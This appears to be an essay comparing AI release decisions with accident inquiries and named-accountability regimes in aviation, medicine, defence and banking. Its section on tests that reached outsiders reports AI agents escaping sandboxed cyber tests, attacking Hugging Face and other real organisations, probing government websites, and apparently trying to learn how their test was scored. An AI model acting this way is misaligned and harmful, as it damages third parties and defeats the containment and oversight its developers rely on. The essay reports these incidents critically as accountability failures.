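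The department argued that elected governments decide how to defend a country, within laws that Congress makes, and that a supplier of aircraft does not choose the missions. It also argued that it would be dangerous for the military to depend on software whose maker could object in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It also thought that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble legally available pieces of data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A company is normally free to decide what it sells. An aircraft manufacturer specifies the conditions in which its aircraft are safe to fly, even though it may not choose the missions.

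Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. The company knows more than the department about how often Claude makes mistakes, so it has good reason to set limits based on reliability. Whether the state should be able to watch its citizens in this way is a political question, on which Amodei has no special authority. But the department has an interest in the answer too, and Congress, which could settle the question, had not done so.

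Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic sued. If the department only wanted a supplier without these conditions, it could have bought from someone else, as it soon did from OpenAI. OpenAI agreed that the department could use its models "for all lawful purposes", subject to safety and oversight protocols. Tom's Guide reports that a senior OpenAI executive left in protest.

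If a rule permits every lawful use, somebody still has to decide what is lawful. In practice that will often be the department's own lawyers, who work for the customer. Under Anthropic's rule, an unelected chief executive made the decision. Voters have little control over either, although they can replace the government that employs the lawyers. This dispute was unusual because the people on each side were publicly known. Amodei refused in his own name and Hegseth made his demand in public, so journalists, judges and members of Congress could question both.

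### Tests that reached outsiders

Developers test whether their models can break into computers, and they are supposed to do this in closed environments where a successful attack harms nobody. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of one of these tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents running had joined the attack. The attacking agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

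The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore could not have told Hugging Face where the attack came from until a week after it ended. A developer that runs a dangerous test should at least know when the test has escaped, and by that standard OpenAI's monitoring failed as badly as its containment.

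Anthropic had similar accidents. At the end of July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest break-in was in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Whether Anthropic was slow to disclose the incidents depends on when it discovered each break-in and when it told the organisation concerned, which matters more to the victims than the date of a public statement.

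OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. It stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic had already halted cyber tests by outside firms and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies took these expensive steps without an order from a regulator, but after the damage had occurred.

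Someone had approved each of these tests, presumably believing that the model could not reach the outside world. That belief is easier to justify for one test than for a whole programme. If a developer runs 50,000 sessions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a real computer, it should expect five escapes, and the chance of having none is less than 1%. An engineer who approves a single session can honestly call its risk negligible, but the person who approves the programme cannot say the same of the total risk if anyone has calculated it.

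The organisations the agents broke into had not accepted any of this risk. Hugging Face does benefit when developers find out what their models can do before criminals get hold of them, but developers can find this out without exposing a stranger's computers. The developers chose how isolated the tests would be. Better isolation would have taken them more time and money, and Hugging Face bore the consequences of the weaker isolation they chose.

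OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models were responsible, and neither blamed the machines in the way Nissenbaum feared. It is much less clear who at either company judged the isolation good enough, or whether that person could have refused to start the tests until someone checked it.

### Estimates and names

| Decision | Estimate of the harm beforehand | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
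| Adult content in ChatGPT | Age checks misjudged about 12% of minors | Altman, who announced the plan |
| New self-harm rules at OpenAI | None published | Unknown; the Raines blame Altman and unnamed staff |
| Romantic chats with children at Meta | None published | Three departments and the chief ethicist |
| Grok's editing of photographs | None published | Unknown |
| Not reporting the Tumbler Ridge account | A judgment about one user, without a number | Unnamed leaders at OpenAI |
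| Military use without Anthropic's limits | None published | Hegseth demanded it; Amodei refused |
| Tests that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic | None published | Unknown |

Companies may have made estimates that they never published, but the gaps in the table are large and don't obviously correspond to how serious the harms are. OpenAI measured how often software misjudged a teenager's age, which is fairly easy to do. Its figures on suicidal users came almost three years after it released ChatGPT, too late to inform the release or either change to the self-harm rules.

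Only the plan for adult content had both a published number and a named person responsible for it, and it never launched. One case isn't enough to establish that the number or the name stopped it, and investors may have ended the plan for other reasons. Still, the people who objected knew how many minors the age checks would let through, and they knew they had to persuade Altman. The employees worried about the account in British Columbia also knew whom to persuade, but they had no comparable figure for how often a user like that goes on to kill.

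## What accident inquiries in other industries found about who decided

Investigators of some well-known accidents in other industries established who made the decisions, what those people knew and who objected. Outsiders rarely learn these things about AI releases.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA knew that O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, and it had listed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

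The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They feared that the rubber O-rings would stiffen in the cold and seal the booster joints too slowly. On a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

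George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. The evidence partly supported him. The 53-degree flight had the worst leakage, but a flight at 75 degrees had leaked too, and when asked to quantify his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't.

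Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly testified that the senior manager, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund changed his position, and the four managers present recommended launching. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

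Lund said afterwards that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a launch was safe. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. The people on the call mostly compared damaged flights with each other and left out the warm flights that had come back intact. Including those flights would have given them stronger evidence. All four flights with O-ring temperatures of 63°F or below had come back with damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300.

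The officials with the final say knew nothing about the argument. Mulloy reported to Stanley Reinartz, who reported to Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, who reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. Reinartz's deputy advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. Around 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy did call Aldrich, because the ships that recover used boosters were in heavy seas and NASA might lose some parachutes. NASA's written launch criteria required them to discuss the ships but did not cover O-ring temperature. Mulloy thought that matter was settled at his level and didn't mention it.

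Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all told the Rogers Commission that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Their ignorance excuses them for that night, but it is a weaker excuse for the system they ran, which had let Mulloy waive a launch restriction on the O-rings six times in a row without telling them. NASA's booster staff also did not count O-ring damage as an anomaly, so the damage never appeared in the anomaly log sent to Aldrich's office.

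Aldrich heard another objection directly but did not recognize it as one. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, was worried about ice on the launch pad, though ice did not cause the accident. The head of its shuttle division told his managers at the site to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. By their account, they told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. Aldrich thought this meant the ice added a small risk, and the Commission agreed that Rockwell's recommendation had been ambiguous.

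### Normalisation of deviance

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. That could describe managers who risked lives to keep to a schedule. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Commission criticised Mulloy especially harshly, and that NASA was cutting safety programmes while pressure for more flights grew.

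The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the main subject of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She had expected to find that managers broke rules, but found that they had mostly followed them. She called the problem the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept something its own standards once treated as a fault.

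The designers had not intended the O-rings to suffer any damage. When one did, engineers investigated, found that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and approved the next flight. They then treated that amount of damage as normal and judged slightly worse damage against it. Thiokol's managers reasoned the same way the night before the launch, when they argued that a ring could survive erosion three times as deep as the worst so far. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, rejected this reasoning because the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Any erosion meant that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could know how bad the erosion might get.

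On Vaughan's account, Mulloy sincerely thought the risk acceptable and had reached that view through NASA's official procedures. If she is right, the threat of punishment would have done little to deter him, because he didn't think he was doing anything that deserved it, and a successor with the same training would probably have made the same decision. But her account does not excuse everyone. Reinartz did not tell Aldrich, despite specific advice to do so, and Lund dropped a recommendation that his own engineers still supported.

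The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 gives some support to Vaughan's theory, which she had published seven years earlier and so could not have fitted to the accident. Columbia broke up on its way home because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as a repair job.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

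Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The main account of how Boeing came to sell such an aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but they quote extensively from Boeing's own documents.

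The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft manufacturers to do much of its safety checking. These people know the aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA does not have the staff to check everything itself. But Boeing still pays the employees who check its aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

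In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. At least four of the authorised employees knew about this test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no legal duty to share the result. In 2015 one of the authorised employees asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. Colleagues dismissed another concern, raised after a test flight in 2016, about MCAS activating repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the crashes.

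Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Minutes from 2013 record a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". This looks less like the normalisation of deviance than the Challenger O-ring decisions do, because the people at the meeting wrote down a commercial reason for playing down MCAS. They may also have believed that it was a minor change.

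Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was among the managers who approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. He had relied on engineers who did not report to him. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me", he said. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

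In August 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. One of the authorised employees agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft without telling the airlines about the fault, and about 200 were in service by the first crash. Delaying the repair may have been defensible, since the alert was not essential under the safety rules, but hiding the fault was harder to defend because the pilots' manual described the alert as if it worked.

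Boeing paid heavily for the crashes, but few individuals faced any legal penalty. The company dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who left with about $62 million in shares and pension. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, the technical pilot who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 settlement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected that deal. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the case at the government's request, after a new settlement that did not require a guilty plea.

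### Nimrod XV230

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Haddon-Cave, to review the loss. In *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called it "an accident waiting to happen" with organisational and managerial causes.

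The Nimrod had a safety case, the kind of evidence-backed argument that OpenAI proposes to work towards for training its models. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew it up, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, in an extract reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

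The people who wrote the safety case mostly assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry the impression that it had finished. At the ministry, the team's leader left the safety case to a subordinate, who left it to an inexperienced safety manager. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

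Nobody seems to have argued over the safety case as Boisjoly argued over the O-rings. The clearest warning came in November 2004, when a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, but nobody redid the analysis in response. Everyone could assume that somebody else had checked. When three reviewers sign a document, fewer than 1% of dangers get past them if each independently catches 80%, but 20% do if the second and third simply trust the first.

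Haddon-Cave thought responsibility for the Nimrod's safety was far too diffuse, but he still assigned blame and named ten people. His terms of reference, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, asked him to establish where responsibility lay. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, he named people only where he thought it "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". The armed forces later made named officers answerable for risks to life.

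He managed this without legal powers to compel evidence, while working in the ministry's own building with some of its staff. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, still thought his conclusions left no doubt that he was independent.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In some small General Motors cars, a knock or a heavy key ring could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM took 11 years to recall about 2.6 million cars. It had linked 13 deaths to the switch by June 2014, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

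Insurance Journal (2014) reported that GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its board hired Anton Valukas, chairman of a law firm that already worked for GM, to investigate the ignition switch flaws. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

GM engineers had known since the early 2000s that some of the company's cars could stall. In November 2004 they took possible repairs to two committees, but no repair followed. They had classed stalling as an inconvenience because the driver could still steer and brake, so GM would pay for a repair only if it made business sense. They had not realised that the ignition switch also turned off the airbags. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, notes that one of the committees included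 specialists in different parts of the car so that someone would notice such connections.

Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan, then left the room and did nothing. The "GM salute" meant crossing your arms and pointing at someone else (The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*). An engineer who wanted to object again had no particular person to persuade. Valukas wrote that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable" (quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*).

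Barra said the investigation had found no cover-up and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost (DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*). But Valukas wrote that he could not rule out that cost-cutting had played a part (quoted in Boosting Learning's *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures*, 2014). Both statements can be true, because a company can teach its engineers not to propose expensive repairs without any of them deciding to put cost ahead of safety.

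The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objected that Valukas had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims and had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the dangerous switch. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his work "a corporate defense against criminal charges". Valukas harshly criticized GM's culture, which suggests he was not simply protecting his client. His conclusion that Barra and other top officials had known few details deserves more caution, because she had helped hire him.

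Fifteen employees left GM, and the company disciplined five more. GM paid $900 million in 2015 to settle a criminal case, and prosecutors charged no individuals.

### How the warnings got lost

| | Who had the warning | Why the decision-makers did not act on it | What happened if nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers | Managers settled the dispute below the top level | The launch went ahead |
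| 737 MAX | Boeing's test pilot, engineers and authorised employees | Neither Teal nor the FAA heard the main facts | Boeing kept selling the aircraft |
| Nimrod | People who knew of the burst pipe in 2004 | Each organisation relied on another's checks | The aircraft kept flying |
| GM | Engineers who knew that cars stalled | The committees did not connect the switch with the airbags | The cars stayed on the road |

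Managers can filter out an important objection even if each of them behaves reasonably. If a concern has to pass through four managers, and each passes on 70% of what he hears, only 24% of concerns reach the top. Passing on everything isn't a good solution either, because Mulloy was right that his office dealt with many problems Aldrich did not need to know about. A better rule would be to pass on any dispute in which the specialists still disagree, even if their managers consider it settled, and that rule would have brought Boisjoly's objection to Aldrich.

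The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose engineers think a launch has a 10% chance of disaster. They will cancel it if they need to be 99% sure that it is safe, but go ahead if they need to be 99% sure that it will fail. The same is true of any risk between 1% and 99%, so whoever decides which side has to prove its case largely decides the outcome. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had also reversed the burden of proof in the argument about ice.

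Requiring a committee to agree can make a launch safer but a recall slower. GM's committees failed to act on a repair they were considering, which left the dangerous switch in place. An AI developer that lets any of eight people veto a release should therefore not require all eight to agree before withdrawing a model.

The people responsible for safety often had a deadline to meet as well. Mulloy had to get the boosters ready on time, and after the MAX's first flight Boeing gave Teal stock for keeping to the schedule. Independent reviewers without a deadline still need a reason to check carefully and the power to make others act on what they find. QinetiQ had no aircraft to deliver and still approved reports it had not read, and managers at the FAA sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

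### Hindsight and the accidents that did not happen

In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how much hindsight affects judgments of negligence. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. They told others that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and most of them judged the city negligent.

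Investigators already know the outcome when they choose which documents to quote. The House committee received about 600,000 pages on the 737 MAX, and the 2015 question about a single sensor came from one email exchange. Boeing's engineers probably asked thousands of similar questions, most of which turned out not to matter. To judge fairly the person who dismissed this one, we would need to know whether it stood out at the time. The simulator test is stronger evidence, because someone had already called the result catastrophic and Boeing's staff recorded it in at least six internal documents.

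The argument about ice is a useful check on hindsight because the ice did no harm, and the Rogers Commission still called the decision to launch questionable, given what Rockwell had told NASA. Its members knew the shuttle had been lost, though, so they may have been harsher than they would have been after a safe flight.

Studying only failures also hides how often launches succeed despite an objection. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 launches, 100 of them over an engineer's objection. Six of those 100 end in disaster, and so do four of the other 900. Investigators will find an ignored objection behind six of the ten disasters and may conclude that managers should always listen. But managers will remember that 94 of the 100 objections were followed by safe launches. Each group needs the other's figures to see that disaster was about 13 times as likely after an objection, and that heeding every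 objection would have meant cancelling 94 safe launches to prevent six disasters.

That trade might be worth making for a crewed rocket but not for a minor software update. Companies could work out their own figures if they recorded every serious objection and what happened afterwards, including when nothing went wrong.

On 27 January, the day before the accident, the same management team called off Challenger's launch because of high crosswinds, without any engineer having to win an argument with a senior manager.

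## Regimes that make a named person answer for a release

Several industries, like Britain's armed forces since the Nimrod review, require a named person to answer for dangerous decisions. In some, that person must approve the decision beforehand, while in others they may face punishment afterwards even if they approved nothing.

### Power over the money and the aircraft

Under Part 5 of the US aviation regulations, an airline must name an accountable executive. This executive has the final say over the airline's operations and controls their funding and staffing, so she can't blame someone else for refusing to pay for a repair. She signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the airline's safety performance and must act if it is poor. The airline must also specify which managers may accept a safety risk, so she doesn't have to approve every flight. Since 2024 the rule has also covered large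 aircraft manufacturers. If an airline breaks the rule, the regulator can fine it or suspend its certificate, so the penalty usually falls on the company rather than the executive.

British military aviation has three levels of duty holder: the head of the service, a senior commander below him, and usually the commander of the air station. Each is personally accountable in law for keeping risks to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A station commander who lacks the money or people to reduce a risk must refer it to the duty holder above him, and he must stop the flying involved if the risk is not tolerable. He can delegate the safety work but stays accountable for it. If someone dies, he may face a coroner's questions, disciplinary action or prosecution.

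### The person who releases each batch of medicine

In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. Directive 2001/83/EC requires each manufacturer to have at least one, normally with a relevant degree and two years of practical experience. She must ensure that the factory made and tested the batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require, then sign a register. She may rely on test results from colleagues or other factories but remains responsible for the certificate. If she neglects her duties, the authorities can suspend her while they investigate, so she could lose her profession as well as her job.

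The manufacturer pays her salary, as Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft for the regulator. But if she does nothing, the batch stays in the warehouse, so she is in a stronger position than an adviser who must persuade someone to stop a release.

Her job is also easier than an AI executive's because regulators have already weighed the medicine's benefits against its side effects. She certifies that the batch matches what they approved and doesn't have to decide whether a drug that cures 1,000 patients and harms two should be on sale.

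### Sending larger risks to more senior people

The US military asks officials to decide how much risk is tolerable. Under MIL-STD-882E, its system safety standard, engineers list the ways a new missile or aircraft could hurt people, reduce those risks as far as they can, and rate the remaining risks by severity and probability.

| Chance over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
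|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An accident is catastrophic if it kills someone, totally and permanently disables someone, or costs at least $10 million. The programme manager may accept low and medium risks, but only the executive who oversees a group of programmes may accept a serious risk, and only the head of acquisition for the whole service may accept a high one. A representative of the future users must also agree to any serious or high risk. All this must happen before the system exposes anyone to the hazard.

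A programme manager whose missile is late therefore can't accept its worst risks himself. But the engineers who rate the risks usually work for him. If they put the chance of a fatal accident at one in two million instead of one in 500,000, the risk drops from serious to medium, and he can accept it himself.

### Punishing whoever was in charge

US food and drug law can punish executives for violations they did not approve. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971. They still found signs of rodents when they returned to Baltimore in 1972. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted.

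The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975. His fine was $250. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he intended or knew about it, though he could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had found no evidence that anyone at the company knew the eggs were contaminated when it sold them.

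This doctrine gives executives a reason to look for bad news, because ignorance won't protect them. It is harsh on an executive who looked carefully and missed something, and it depends on prosecutors to choose suitable cases. It also produces no record of who made the decision.

Nuclear law is mainly about who pays. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, a plant's operator is liable for an accident even if it did nothing wrong, and victims generally can't sue the company that supplied a faulty valve. Lawyers call this channelling. It tells victims whom to claim from, and because the operator must carry insurance, they can expect some money. The United States has a similar scheme under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act's cap on liability does not limit the damage an accident can do. The paper also notes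 that nuclear operators are liable for harm by outsiders if security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should bear responsibility for misuse in the same way.

Channelling makes a company liable, but its managers can still avoid unwelcome information. Japanese law made TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, liable without limit. Yet research that Kierans and colleagues cite found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence.

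### Britain's regime for senior bankers

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The government responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises their conduct. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the regime works.

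A regulator must approve a bank's chief executive, finance chief and head of operations as fit for the job before they take it, as well as the directors who chair the board and its main committees. Each has a statement of responsibilities that lists what he or she must answer for. Regulators also require the bank to make somebody responsible for certain duties, including its use of outside suppliers and its arrangements for whistleblowers. The bank combines all this in a map of who manages what, so a regulator can spot gaps before anything goes wrong. Below this level, the bank itself certifies staff whose jobs involve significant risk.

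If the bank breaks a rule, a regulator can punish the senior manager responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who asked sensible questions, checked the answers and acted on what she learned can therefore avoid a penalty even if she oversaw a failure. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before the regime began.

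This already applies to banks' use of AI. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) reports that the regulators considered a separate responsibility for AI but found little support. They instead confirmed that the manager in charge of a business area answers for the AI used there. If a British bank uses a model to assess loan applications, the head of retail lending must be able to show how she supervised it. She may find it much harder to find out who at the developer decided the model was ready.

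### TSB's computer migration

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its services from the computers of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's new owner, Sabadell, had built the platform for the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, describes how the bank decided to make the move.

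Abarca was accountable for designing and carrying out the migration. The bank's risk register named him as owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services, and he was responsible for the relationship with SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, so he knew the supplier well but may have found it harder to doubt.

TSB first planned to switch in November 2017. By September the work was late, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing the switch. TSB then announced that it would switch in the first quarter of 2018, nearly a month before its board approved a new plan. In January the bank's risk staff warned that switching in April would mean departing from three of the plan's 15 principles for limiting risk.

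Returning to the old system after the switch would be practically impossible. A developer likewise can't undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because it can't recall the copies.

SABIS depended on 85 other suppliers. On 5 April it sent Abarca a letter expressing confidence that the platform was ready, although some tests were unfinished. It had received confirmations from some of its most important suppliers and expected others, but the confirmations contained caveats. Abarca did not find out whether SABIS had examined them critically. He told the board in one paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter, but he left the letter out of the board's papers.

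Those papers included a 972-page memo, dated 14 April, for a meeting on 18 April. At two minutes a page, it would have taken more than 32 hours to read. Each head of a business area had signed a statement that the area was ready, and the statements were identical except for an extra paragraph in Abarca's. TSB also had the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends for AI companies, and outside consultants had written more than 40 reports.

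The data moved successfully over the weekend of 20 to 22 April, but customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and all 550 branches were affected. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service to return, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England's announcement of Abarca's penalty four months later. The PRA set his fine at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled.

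The PRA fined Abarca for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly, not for recommending the switch. This was a fair test of his conduct, because he could easily have requested the suppliers' caveats and shown the letter to the board. But if the platform had worked, the PRA would probably never have examined the letter.

The case also shows that a risk owner and an approver can be different people. The board authorised a subcommittee to approve the start of the migration, while the PRA penalised Abarca, who was responsible for the supplier. The directors had an excuse, since Abarca had not given them the letter, but they could still have asked for it or refused to decide on a 972-page memo in four days.

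### Whether a name changes what people do

The PRA found that 94% of the senior managers it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour, and about 95% of firms said it had a positive effect on individuals. These figures are encouraging but weak evidence, because the respondents were giving their own regulator their opinion of its rules. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered fewer than 10% of some 1,500 financial institutions. The survey also had no comparison group, and British banks were changing for other reasons after the financial crisis.

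Regulators have imposed few penalties. The journalist Huw Jones reported that this surprised lawyers when the PRA published its evaluation. The first prominent case involved Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who tried to identify a whistleblower. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and Barclays took £500,000 from his bonus. Jones puts the fine at £1.1 million, which is about the sum of the two.

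The small number of fines could mean that managers behave well or that cases are hard to prove. The PRA says it relies on the regime more for supervision than for punishment. A supervisor worried about a bank's new software can ask one person what they have done about it and may get it fixed without a fine, a benefit that enforcement figures would not show.

The evidence from TSB is mixed. Abarca, who was named as responsible for the risk, helped delay the migration when it wasn't ready. Seven months later he accepted a supplier's letter without checking the basis for it. The identical statements from TSB's business heads look like box-ticking, since they are unlikely to have all faced the same problems and described them in the same words.

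The government also thinks the regime creates too much paperwork. According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), ministers and regulators want to cut its burden by half while keeping individual accountability. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) simplified the statements of responsibilities, among other things. HM Treasury proposed taking the certification of less senior staff out of legislation, but nobody has proposed to stop naming the senior managers.

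People who must answer for an outcome may also protect themselves in ways that harm others. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart-bypass patients by surgeon and hospital. Surgeons could improve their figures by avoiding difficult operations, and the economist David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that publishing the rates shifted surgery towards healthier patients and led to worse results for sicker ones. An AI executive could similarly refuse to release a useful medical model because people would blame her for its mistakes but not for withholding it from patients it might have helped.

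The PRA heard a related worry that cautious banks would keep appointing people like their existing executives, because such candidates seemed the easiest to get approved. It also found that regulators seldom used their power to approve a manager for a limited time or with conditions. A company could set similar limits on the executive it chooses to approve AI releases, for example by letting her approve only small releases in her first year.

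Naming one person can also make a scapegoat of a junior employee, but Abarca had real authority over the supplier and chose what to tell the board.

### A risk-acceptance ladder for a model release

An AI developer could use the American military's matrix with different ranks. In the version below, whoever accepts a risk signs for a particular model, group of users and period. Nobody can pass a decision down to a lower rank, and the release does not go ahead until the right person signs.

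| Remaining risk | Who may accept it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Product manager | Nobody |
| Medium | Head of product | The lead evaluator, on the test results |
| Serious | Chief executive | Someone who represents the people at risk |
| High | The chair of the board's safety committee, after the committee votes | The same representative and an outside reviewer |

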